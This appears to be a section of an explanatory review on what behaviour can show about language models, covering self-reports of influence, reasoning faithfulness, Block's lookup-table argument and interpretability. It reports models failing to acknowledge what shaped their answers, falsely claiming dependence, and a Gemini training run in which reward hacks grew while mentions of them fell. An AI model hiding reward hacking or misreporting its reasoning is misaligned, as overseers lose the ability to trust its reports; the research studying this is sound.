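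balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions named + share of non-influential suggestions not named).

A model that always names the suggestion scores 0.50, as does one that never names it.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with one correct and one wrong suggestion. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of the models.

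| Model | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

When a suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models named it only 1% to 31% of the time. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, named suggestions more often but also named many that had made no difference.

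Claude Opus 5.5 was about five times as likely to name a suggestion that had influenced its answer as one that hadn't, so a mention is fairly good evidence of influence. But "none" is almost no evidence that the suggestion didn't matter, because the model wrote it in 90% of cases where the suggestion had mattered and 98% of cases where it hadn't. With GPT-5 mini, neither a mention nor a "none" is very informative.

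The models' answers may have reflected a different sense of "depended on" from the one the researchers intended. A stricter instruction defined the phrase to mean that the answer would have been different without the information. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on the same questions only from 0.53 to 0.57 and didn't raise the scores of two other open models, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test on the commercial models. They did check the rest of those models' responses for any acknowledgment of the influence, and found one in no more than 3% of the influential cases they examined.

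The type of source also affected what models named. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of the user suggestions that had influenced its answers. When an answer key appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, the model named the key in 92% of the cases where it had influenced the answer and never when it hadn't. But when the system prompt stated the answer as context, the model named that note almost every time, whether or not its answer had depended on it.

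### Training a model on its own counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained open models to do better, using a method called CREDIT that needs no human labels.

1. The model answers a question with a suggestion or other information in the prompt, and writes a line about what it relied on.
2. The removal test determines whether the information was influential.
3. A program replaces only that last line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line reads "none".
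4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86 on 105 new trivia questions with user suggestions. Before training, it named none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards, it missed 14% of them and wrongly named 14% of the suggestions that had no influence. Three other open models reached between 0.85 and 0.90. Shuffling the new lines among the training examples left the score at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Qwen3-8B also improved from 0.53 to 0.79 on the larger set used for the commercial models, which hadn't been trained this way.

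Another version of Qwen3-8B learned to acknowledge influential suggestions in its written reasoning instead. It did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line still scored 0.50, so training the reasoning did not correct the final line.

### Agreeing with a suggestion the model did not need

The simple rule of naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does surprisingly well on this test, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. But users can already see when the two match, so they learn nothing new from the rule. Cases are harder when the model agrees with the user but might have given the same answer anyway.

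For example, a user asks how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggests 32, which is correct. The trained Qwen3-8B answered 32 both with the suggestion and in all four runs without it, so the suggestion did not influence the answer. The model attributed the answer to its own knowledge of the game at the end of its reasoning, but in its final line it named the suggestion and falsely wrote that it would not have given this answer without it.

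Almost all the trained model's false attributions were of this kind. Across user suggestions and five other types of information, it wrongly named as influences 19% of the non-influential items that agreed with its answer, but only 0.4% of those that didn't. Training still raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 on cases where the item agreed with the answer. The matching rule can score only 0.50 on these cases.

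The Monopoly answer is also overdetermined, since the suggestion and the model's knowledge were each enough to produce it. The model may have copied "32" from the prompt even though it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model used it internally. "Non-influential" therefore means only that removing the suggestion didn't change the answer.

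The researchers also do not claim that the trained model observes its own processing. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87. The statement adds some information, but a model could predict influence fairly well by learning which questions it tends to find hard.

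Some of the labels are doubtful too. In one case, the user suggested "raindrops", and three of the four runs without the suggestion gave "rain". The test counted the suggestion as influential, although it had changed only the wording. Annotators questioned 8 of the 100 labels they checked, all from cases that the trained model had apparently got wrong.

### New kinds of information

CREDIT's training data covered four types of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results from a tool and answers from another AI system. If the model learned to recognise dependence in general, it should also do well on types it wasn't trained on. The table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the 105 trivia questions.

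| Source of the suggested answer | In CREDIT's training data? | Before training | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
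| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The improvement carried over to two of the three new types, but with different wording the gains shrank to 0.04 for tags and 0.08 for claimed expertise. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at recognising when it had depended on tool outputs, because it learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Part of what the model learned seems to be how to report particular kinds of source.

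None of these sources is a training example or a spurious cue, so "none" is the correct final line in this test whether the model recalls the right label from memory or works it out. Teaching a model to report memorisation in the same way would require answers from versions of it trained with and without each item, which are much harder to obtain than answers without a suggestion.

When a suggestion is easy to remove, running the model without it is also more accurate than asking the model about it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one such extra run reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though they call this estimate optimistic.

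### Changing the reasoning before the answer

The steps a reasoning model writes before answering might seem more trustworthy than an explanation added afterwards. If the answer depends on those steps, changing them should change the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in *RFEval* on twelve open models from 2025, using 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and law. They placed a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

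They call a model's reasoning on a problem faithful if the response is consistent and the inserted argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. A response is consistent if each part supports the same conclusion as the part before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that part. They counted only problems on which the inserted argument contradicted the model's original conclusion.

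Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the model originally answers 12. In the inserted text, 10% is 8 and half of that is wrongly given as 3, for a total of 11. The table shows how this scheme would classify three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Consistent | Effect | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 11 and answers 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts 11, then answers 12 without comment | No | Yes | No |
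| Points out that half of 8 is 4 and answers 12 | Yes | No | No |

A good mathematician would write the third continuation, so "unfaithful" is a misleading label for it. Han and colleagues classified 49.7% of all responses as unfaithful, including any open corrections that returned to the original conclusion. However, they found that the main cause of failure was inconsistency after the insertion. Many models changed direction without identifying the mistake, or reached one conclusion in the reasoning and gave another as the answer.

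The share of faithful responses ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. It averaged 24% in programming and 28% in mathematics, compared with 70% in law. In mathematics and programming, a model may find the answer from the question regardless of the inserted text. It might have memorised the answer or worked it out again without writing down the steps, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

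A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its faithfulness. After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks, the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful responses from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that this training mostly rewards a correct final answer and the right format, whether or not the reasoning supports the answer.

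A faithful response shows that an inserted flawed argument can determine the model's conclusion, but not that the model's own reasoning determined its original answer. Another model, OpenAI's o3, wrote the inserted arguments, and the model being tested may treat them differently from its own text.

### When training penalises what the model writes

Training can also change what a model mentions without making the behaviour less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended) to a model's written reasoning.

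Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the associated features did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

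After Google hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though it rests on a comparison of two runs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Some models can also shape their reasoning when asked. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability. The ability makes it easier for a model to leave out what its answer depended on, but a high score doesn't show that the model hides anything.

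### Written reasoning as evidence of cause

Written reasoning is most useful when a model would be unlikely to produce it without the suspected cause. In the altered riddle about the lions, for example, the models wrote that the animals would be dead or too weak. This fits only the original riddle, so it is evidence of recall even though the models didn't mention remembering anything. A fluent and correct explanation of the resultative is weaker evidence, because a model could produce one even if it hadn't used the construction to choose the label.

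If the model's reasoning doesn't mention a cause, that is even weaker evidence that the cause had no effect, especially if training may have penalised mentioning it. If a model's reasoning on the hammering item never refers to shared words, a researcher still has to test whether overlap affected the answer. If the model also answers "entailment" when "bought" replaces "hammered", and writes that the buying made the metal flat, the explanation fits the label rather than the meaning of the sentence.

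## What behaviour alone can and cannot establish

A model's behaviour is the outputs it produces for given inputs, including its labels, its answers to edited questions and its explanations. Most outsiders can study only this behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour, however long, can settle how a system arrives at its answers.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block attacked the strongest version he could find of the idea behind the test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

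1. People can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
2. A huge team could in principle list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team could write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds one that matches everything typed so far.
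4. This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it fits the definition of intelligence.
5. But all it does is look up lines that other people thought of. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. A capacity for sensible replies is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the system produces them.

Block allowed that a system could be intelligent without working the way people do, as Martians with very different minds could be. His argument excludes only certain ways of producing an answer, of which lookup is the clearest example.

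Step 5 has critics. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a program could generate the table automatically from a working model of a human mind. The table might then be an optimised form of that mind, so we couldn't just assume it has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

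These disputes matter less for finding the source of a correct label, because Steps 1 to 4 are enough to show that pure lookup could produce a perfect score. A lookup table also needs far fewer entries for a classification test than for an hour of conversation. A benchmark of 10,000 items needs only 10,000 entries, and contaminated training data could supply all of them.

### How quickly the table grows

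If the judge can choose among b remarks at each of n turns, the table needs bⁿ entries for the last turn alone. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

McDermott limited each remark to 500 characters, drawn mostly from the 10,000 commonest words, and still counted about 10^367 possible remarks at a single turn. Over 50 turns this comes to more than 10^18,000 conversations. (The paper prints 10^17,500, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

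The number of possible inputs grows in the same way in smaller cases. With 100 subjects, 100 verbs, 1,000 objects and 100 adjectives, there are a billion sentences of the form "He hammered the metal flat", and a table with one label for each would fit on a laptop. If the premise contains two such sentences, the table needs 10^18 entries, and if it contains four, the table needs 10^36.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the question is what intelligence is. That reply works as an objection to a definition of intelligence. But whether an existing model is a lookup table is a question of fact, and the size of the table matters a great deal to the answer.

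Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used storage requirements to show that behaviour can rule out a pure lookup table. The storage needed for the answers to one particular test grows in proportion to the test's length, but the storage needed to answer half of all possible tests grows exponentially.

The first generalises from a sample of conversations to all possible ones. Suppose the judge picks k conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. If it could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 0.2% for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

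The second part puts a limit on storage. Shieber calculates that the universe can hold at most about 10^200 bits, based on its size and the smallest region that could hold one bit. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2^n plausible texts of n characters, and 2^n passes 10^200 when n is about 670. A table would therefore run out of room after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

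Block considered adding a ban on exponential growth to the definition of intelligence, but objected that this condition concerns the inside of the machine and so concedes that behaviour alone is not enough. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but shows that a judge can test for it from outside by making one very weak assumption about physics. His argument rules out a pure lookup table, but not a program that works without one. For example, a few lines of code can answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and they will work on sentences of any length.

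### Part memory, part rule

Block also suggested a hybrid that combined a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that responded to keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

McDermott doubts that tricks could shrink the table enough. A program could keep the judge's name in a single slot, so that it needn't store separate conversations for judges named Pradeep and Michio. This saves many entries but barely reduces a number like 10^18,000. Building a program with enough of these techniques to hold a real conversation would require solving many of the problems that AI researchers work on, and it would be odd to still call the techniques tricks.

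The objection from size is strong for open conversation, but it doesn't rule out a hybrid of a rule and stored exceptions, which can do very well on many narrow classification tests. A pure lookup table for the MNLI training examples that fit or contradict the word-overlap rule needs 2,419 entries. The rule plus its 261 stored exceptions labels all of them correctly with about a ninth of the storage, and it would still usually be right on new items with the same balance of examples that fit and contradict the rule.

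Real models also seem to be mixtures, though more complicated ones. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) deny that a language model is a practical approximation of Block's machine. But they accept that models store some passages word for word and use shallow correlations, alongside more sophisticated mechanisms.

### What one correct answer is worth

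Behaviour can't prove that a model used meaning, but it can make that explanation more or less probable. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one explanation over another after seeing an answer equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the answer's probability under the first explanation to its probability under the second.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model responds to meaning or uses a shortcut. The table shows how one correct answer on each of two kinds of item would change that estimate.

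| Item | Chance of a correct answer from meaning | Chance from the shortcut | Ratio | Probability of meaning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut usually gives the right label | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Shortcut usually gives the wrong label | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |

For the first item, the calculation is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51. A correct answer on this item provides almost no evidence, because it was likely under either explanation. Two correct answers on independent items of the second kind raise the probability to 96%. On items of the first kind, it takes 55 correct answers in a row to reach 95%, and a single mistake halves the odds.

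To estimate how a model would score if it relied on the shortcut, a researcher can test a system known to rely on it. BERT scored 16% on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong label, so 20% is a realistic estimate. People's scores are a rough guide to how a model would score if it relied on meaning, provided they took the same test under the same conditions.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) recommends "severe" tests, a term from the philosophy of science for tests that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. The item that 90% of shortcut-driven models would pass is far from severe. Even the item that 20% of them would pass isn't severe on its own.

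The calculation also compares only the explanations that somebody has put into it. Add memorisation as a third possibility, give all three the same starting probability, and suppose that a model with the item stored would answer correctly 95% of the time. After a correct answer on the second kind of item, the probability of meaning is

0.95/(0.95 + 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 45%.

Meaning and memorisation are now both at 45%, and the shortcut is down to 10%. The answer is good evidence against the shortcut, but it does not help distinguish meaning from memory. Nor does it help distinguish meaning from a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as the rule about passives that BERT learned from the HANS-like training data.

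Similar items aren't independent evidence. Suppose a test has 100 sentences from one template, and the model treats them all the same way. If there is a 20% chance that a shortcut works on that template, 100 correct answers raise the probability of meaning to 83%, the same as one correct answer would. One correct answer from each of five unrelated templates raises it above 99.9%. HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, so for some purposes its sample size is closer to 30. Shieber's tiny error rates also hold only for random, independent samples, so they don't apply to 1,000 sentences from a few templates.

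When a model uses both methods, the same figures give an estimate of the mixture. If a share m of its answers comes from meaning and the rest from the shortcut, its expected accuracy on the second kind of item is

0.95m + 0.20(1 − m).

A score of 65% implies that m is 0.6. The same model would score 93% on the first kind of item, where every possible mixture would score between 90% and 95%, so an ordinary benchmark can barely distinguish the mixtures.

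### A rule against counting behaviour

Some researchers would reject this calculation from the start. People readily see minds in machines, as ELIZA's users did, so one could adopt a rule that success on a test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system has or lacks that ability. The reason might be whether the system connects words to things in the world, or whether it has a particular kind of internal representation. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) finds this rule in several well-known criticisms of language models and argues that it leads to an absurd result.

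Let H be the ability, E success on the test and A the theoretical feature. Rushing breaks the rule into four conditions:

1. Success alone leaves the probability of H unchanged.
2. If the feature is present, success raises the probability of H.
3. If the feature is absent, failure lowers the probability of H.
4. After a success, learning that the feature is present raises the probability of H further.

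Together these imply that P(A | failure) is greater than P(A | success), so the system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes. An invented example shows why. The table gives the probability of H in each case.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both rows are lower after a failure, but the first condition requires the overall probability of H to be the same, so the upper row must have more weight after a failure. If the probability of the feature is 25% after a success, it must be 70% after a failure for both columns to average 0.45. By this reasoning, a rubbish bin that ignores our questions is more likely to have the feature than a student who answers them.

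The proof is sound, even if the ability is impossible without the feature. Both figures in the bottom row are then 0, because failure can't lower the ability's probability any further, but the feature still has to be more likely after a failure.

Rushing also rejects a milder rule, that behaviour is only very weak evidence without theoretical support. The argument is that this rule usually leads to the same absurdity, and that where it doesn't, we must think success was very likely anyway, which would make sophisticated behaviour commonplace. This is less convincing, because success really is very likely on many benchmark items. In the 95%/90% example, a correct answer raises the probability of meaning from 50% to only 51%, while a wrong one lowers it to 33%. It isn't absurd for a correct answer to count for so little here, because the item is badly chosen. A better item gives stronger evidence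 without any new theory of the model's internals.

Rushing instead proposes asking how likely the behaviour would be under each plausible account of its causes, and revising those accounts when a model does something unexpected. This is the calculation above, except that a surprising success can also count against a theory of what understanding requires.

### Failure with the ability, success without it

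Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long nested sentence hasn't forgotten English grammar. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that sceptics mostly use this distinction to argue that a model's high score need not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. The distinction also applies to low scores, since a model can have an ability and still make errors.

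If a model that responds to meaning would be right 95% of the time on the item where the shortcut succeeds 20% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model responds to meaning from 50% to 6%. But crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS. If a model that responds to meaning would also be right only 76% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the probability only to 23%, while a right one still raises it to 79%. Failure on a hard or oddly worded item is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, though success can remain fairly informative.

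Any failure can be blamed on a limit on performance rather than a lack of knowledge. Millière and Buckner warn that such a limit needs evidence of its own, which researchers often fail to provide even for people. The explanation is useful when it leads to a prediction. For example, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on sentences with six nested clauses because it had no room to work through them, it should do better when allowed to reason first, and it did by a wide margin. The claim that a model knew the answer but slipped is much less persuasive when no change of conditions gets it to answer correctly.

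A model may also have an ability that a particular task doesn't make it use. Llama 2, for example, could distinguish the two meanings of "so happy that", but the task didn't make it do so. It would be wrong to say either that Llama 2 lacked the distinction or that it understood the sentences.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% on SNLI, which is a reason to doubt that an SNLI score measures a grasp of entailment, even if every label is correct.

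Tests borrowed from psychology have the further problem that a model may have seen them in training. In a false-belief task, a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Kosinski in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. Ullman then made small changes to the tasks, which still required reasoning about false beliefs, and the scores fell sharply. The original tasks had very probably been in the training data.

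Millière and Buckner argue that even if a later model also passed the changed tasks, this wouldn't mean what it means in a child. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that children have a capacity for understanding other minds, including how early it appears and how far it can vary independently of general intelligence. Those reasons support reading a child's score as a sign of that capacity, and nobody has established the equivalent for a language model. The point is fair, but passing would still be evidence that the model didn't rely on the particular stored answers and shortcuts that the changes would defeat.

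Weak construct validity is common. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found that many had problems with the definition of the property being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring of answers.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl suggested a way to do better in 1955. They proposed placing a construct in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things one can observe. Researchers then check many of those relations, because no single correlation can validate a test. For a score that is supposed to measure sensitivity to constructions, the network might include these predictions:

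- Models with high scores also do well on a different task about the same sentences, such as choosing the correct paraphrase.
- Scores depend much less on how common the words are than on which construction the sentence contains.
- Training on contrasts such as "hammered the metal flat" and "bought the metal flat" raises scores on new verbs, while the same amount of training on unrelated text does not.

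If the second prediction failed, a researcher would have learned that the score partly measures familiarity with words.

Correlations between test scores across models are a weak part of such a network. Newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can rise together. Comparing models of similar general ability, or different items within one model, would be more informative. Tests can also agree because they share a flaw. If word overlap gives the right answer in both the entailment task and the paraphrase task, the first prediction will hold even for a model that only counts shared words.

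### Whether to look inside

Millière and Buckner conclude that serious research on what models can do has to go beyond behaviour, because researchers can't learn enough about the mechanism from inputs and outputs alone. They add that finding information in the activations isn't enough either, and compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the letters from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents those letters. They therefore want researchers to intervene on the activations, for example by patching them.

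In one example, researchers tested BERT on sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. They trained probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause, then altered BERT's activations at a hidden verb to indicate the wrong answer, while leaving other information as intact as possible. They then measured how often BERT chose the wrong verb form. A predictable change in errors is evidence that BERT uses information about relative clauses for subject-verb agreement.

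Block's argument supports Millière and Buckner on one point. If two systems respond identically to every possible input, no choice of inputs will separate them. But the explanations researchers want to separate usually predict different answers to some inputs. Replacing "hammered" with "bought", for example, can provide evidence that a model isn't relying on word overlap, without anyone looking inside it. Researchers need internal evidence when the remaining explanations predict the same answer to every input they can try, or when the question is about the mechanism itself. Even then, intervening on any one of several groups of neurons may be enough to change an answer, so one successful intervention needn't identify a unique cause.

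Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic about what internal evidence can show. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing in a single internal feature. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. At the highest level, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that captures the principle behind them.

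Their main example of the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

This is good evidence that the model had a unified representation of the bridge and that the representation could affect its output. It is weaker evidence about any ordinary answer, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in normal use. A feature for a spurious cue could also pass these checks. For example, a feature for "the hypothesis repeats the premise's words" might respond to overlap in any language, respond to nothing else, and control the label. A feature is evidence of meaning only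 if it tracks the property that makes the label correct, even when the cue is present without that property or the property without the cue.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the same model can contain both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. A researcher who finds a mechanism for resultatives therefore still has to show that this mechanism produced the answer to the hammering item.

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods need behavioural evidence. One of their examples is the difference between believing a statement and merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Both states can guide what someone says. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances, since acceptance varies with what is at stake while belief responds to evidence. A probe that separates true statements from false ones in a single setting could be detecting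 belief or acceptance.

A second example comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by producing an electric field, and researchers had studied their nervous systems with signals that covered the whole body. Observations of the fish hunting showed that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. When the researchers switched to narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

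Both examples show that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in varied settings to know what to look for inside it. This doesn't mean that probes and patching are too crude to find it, because researchers can also test a probe in varied settings, as they did with the lie detectors.

Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour is sometimes enough for a practical purpose. They cite research in which made-up answers read more like stories than accurate ones did. A user could rely on this correlation alone to decide which answers to check more carefully. To find out whether telling a story causes a model to invent facts, a researcher would have to ask for the same facts with and without requesting a narrative, and compare the errors.
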